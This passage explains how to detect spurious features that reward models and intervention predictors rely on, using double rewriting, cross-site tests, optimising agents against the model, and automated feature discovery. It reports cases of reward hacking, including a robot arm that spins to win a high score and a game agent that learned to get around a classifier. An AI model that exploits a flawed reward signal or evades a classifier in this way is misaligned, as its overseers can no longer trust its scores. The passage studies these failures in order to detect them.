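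*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a solution for text, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used. A language model rewrites every answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it again, and the analyst compares the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. Any polish that comes from rewriting should then appear in both.

To test this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the typos but not on the first letter. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that made it start with a consonant also corrected the typos, and this version scored −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that the first letter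 has no effect. Across the experiment, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

The method works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. It would fail, for example, if lengthening an answer introduced mistakes that shortening it didn't. For images, an analyst could make a control edit of the same size, such as pasting in a patch of bare floor. Swapping a feature only between similar moments avoids many impossible combinations.

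### Testing on another overseer or site

An analyst can train the model on one overseer's decisions or one site's log and test it on another's. A clear drop in score suggests that the model relies on something that differs between them. This could be a spurious feature, but the second overseer might also be stricter. Training and testing a model on the second overseer's log shows what score was possible there, and asking both overseers to judge the same recordings shows whether their standards differ.

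A model's accuracy can drop even if everyone makes decisions in the same way. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider doctors who act on a patient's underlying condition, when the model has only imperfect measurements of it. If another hospital calibrates its equipment differently, a model that relies on the readings can fail there even though the doctors' judgement is the same.

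If the score holds up, the features the model uses are stable across those two sites. They may still be spurious, because both warehouses might leave yellow pallets beside their busiest shelves.

### Optimising against the model

The remaining probe is to train an agent, preferably in a simulator, to maximise the model's score. The analyst observes what the agent does, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of an agent known to be good, and checks how the model scores both.

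If the model scores behaviour that people consider worse higher than good behaviour, the problem is in the model. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues' model gave the spinning arm a score of 45.0 and a policy that usually reached the target 3.4. If the model scores the good agent higher, the training procedure has failed to find behaviour that the model would score highly, as in the running task.

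Finding no bad behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to learn how to get around the classifier. Tien and colleagues tried a simple safeguard, penalising their agent for straying from the training data, but performance got even worse.

Optimisation also helps with the objection that people can probe only the features they have thought of, because nobody has to suggest speed or signed distance in advance. Software can also suggest candidates by searching labelled data for features that predict the label. *UNMASK* (2026) did this and found length and formatting in a set of human preferences, although nobody had specified them beforehand. It also found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the labels on safety questions, where refusing may well be the right answer. Someone still has to decide whether a predictive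 feature is a good reason for the label.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe why a reward model prefers one answer to another. It then checks each explanation by adding the named feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. With three reward models, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both checks, which is a good reason to test even plausible ones. The method can still miss a feature that is hard to put into words or that never differs between the answers.

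### Stand-in or artefact

A spurious feature may predict interventions because it stands in for a hidden cue, as the pallet does for the shouts. It may also be an artefact, such as a coincidence in a small log or a brake light that accompanies a visible pedestrian. All of these can fail the probes above in the same way but need different remedies.

A reward model can learn to rely on irrelevant features when it can't observe what people's preferences depend on. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for the feeding task without any information about the food, although the preferences depended on where the food ended up. The model gave more weight to a joint angle and two parts of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the food information, it succeeded 97% of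 the time, which was higher than in the main experiment, probably because this test used a larger reward model. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot could do the task without the information that the reward model needed to learn the reward.

If an engineer suspects a particular cue, the simplest test is to measure it, add it to the model and see whether the feature still matters. If nobody knows what the cue is, it can help to show people only the agent's recorded observations, cut off before the original overseer acted, and check whether the feature still correlates with their interventions.

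| Why the feature predicts interventions | New live data from the same site | Replay | Editing only the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a hidden cue | Link remains | Link disappears | Overseer's decision stays the same |
| Accompanies a visible reason | Link remains | Link remains | Overseer's decision stays the same |
| Coincidence in the original log | Link disappears | Link disappears | Overseer's decision stays the same |
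| Is itself a reason | Link remains | Link remains | Overseer's decision changes |

In the warehouse, overseer A stops the robot at 64% of live moments with a pallet and 10% of those without one. On a silent replay, if A assumes that nobody is shouting, both rates are 10%. The test would be less clear if A had learned that pallets mean people are nearby, because A might then use the pallet as a clue when there is no sound.

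An engineer can discard an artefact or collect data in which it no longer accompanies the real reason, but discarding a stand-in may remove the only available trace of the danger. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign but detect other cars slowing down. The car should use that clue, which requires a history of observations. But a model that learns only from recorded drives may use the history to copy its own past actions, so that it starts to turn and keeps turning in circles. Swamy proposes letting the model drive during training and comparing whole journeys with the expert's, so that it learns from histories that include its own mistakes.
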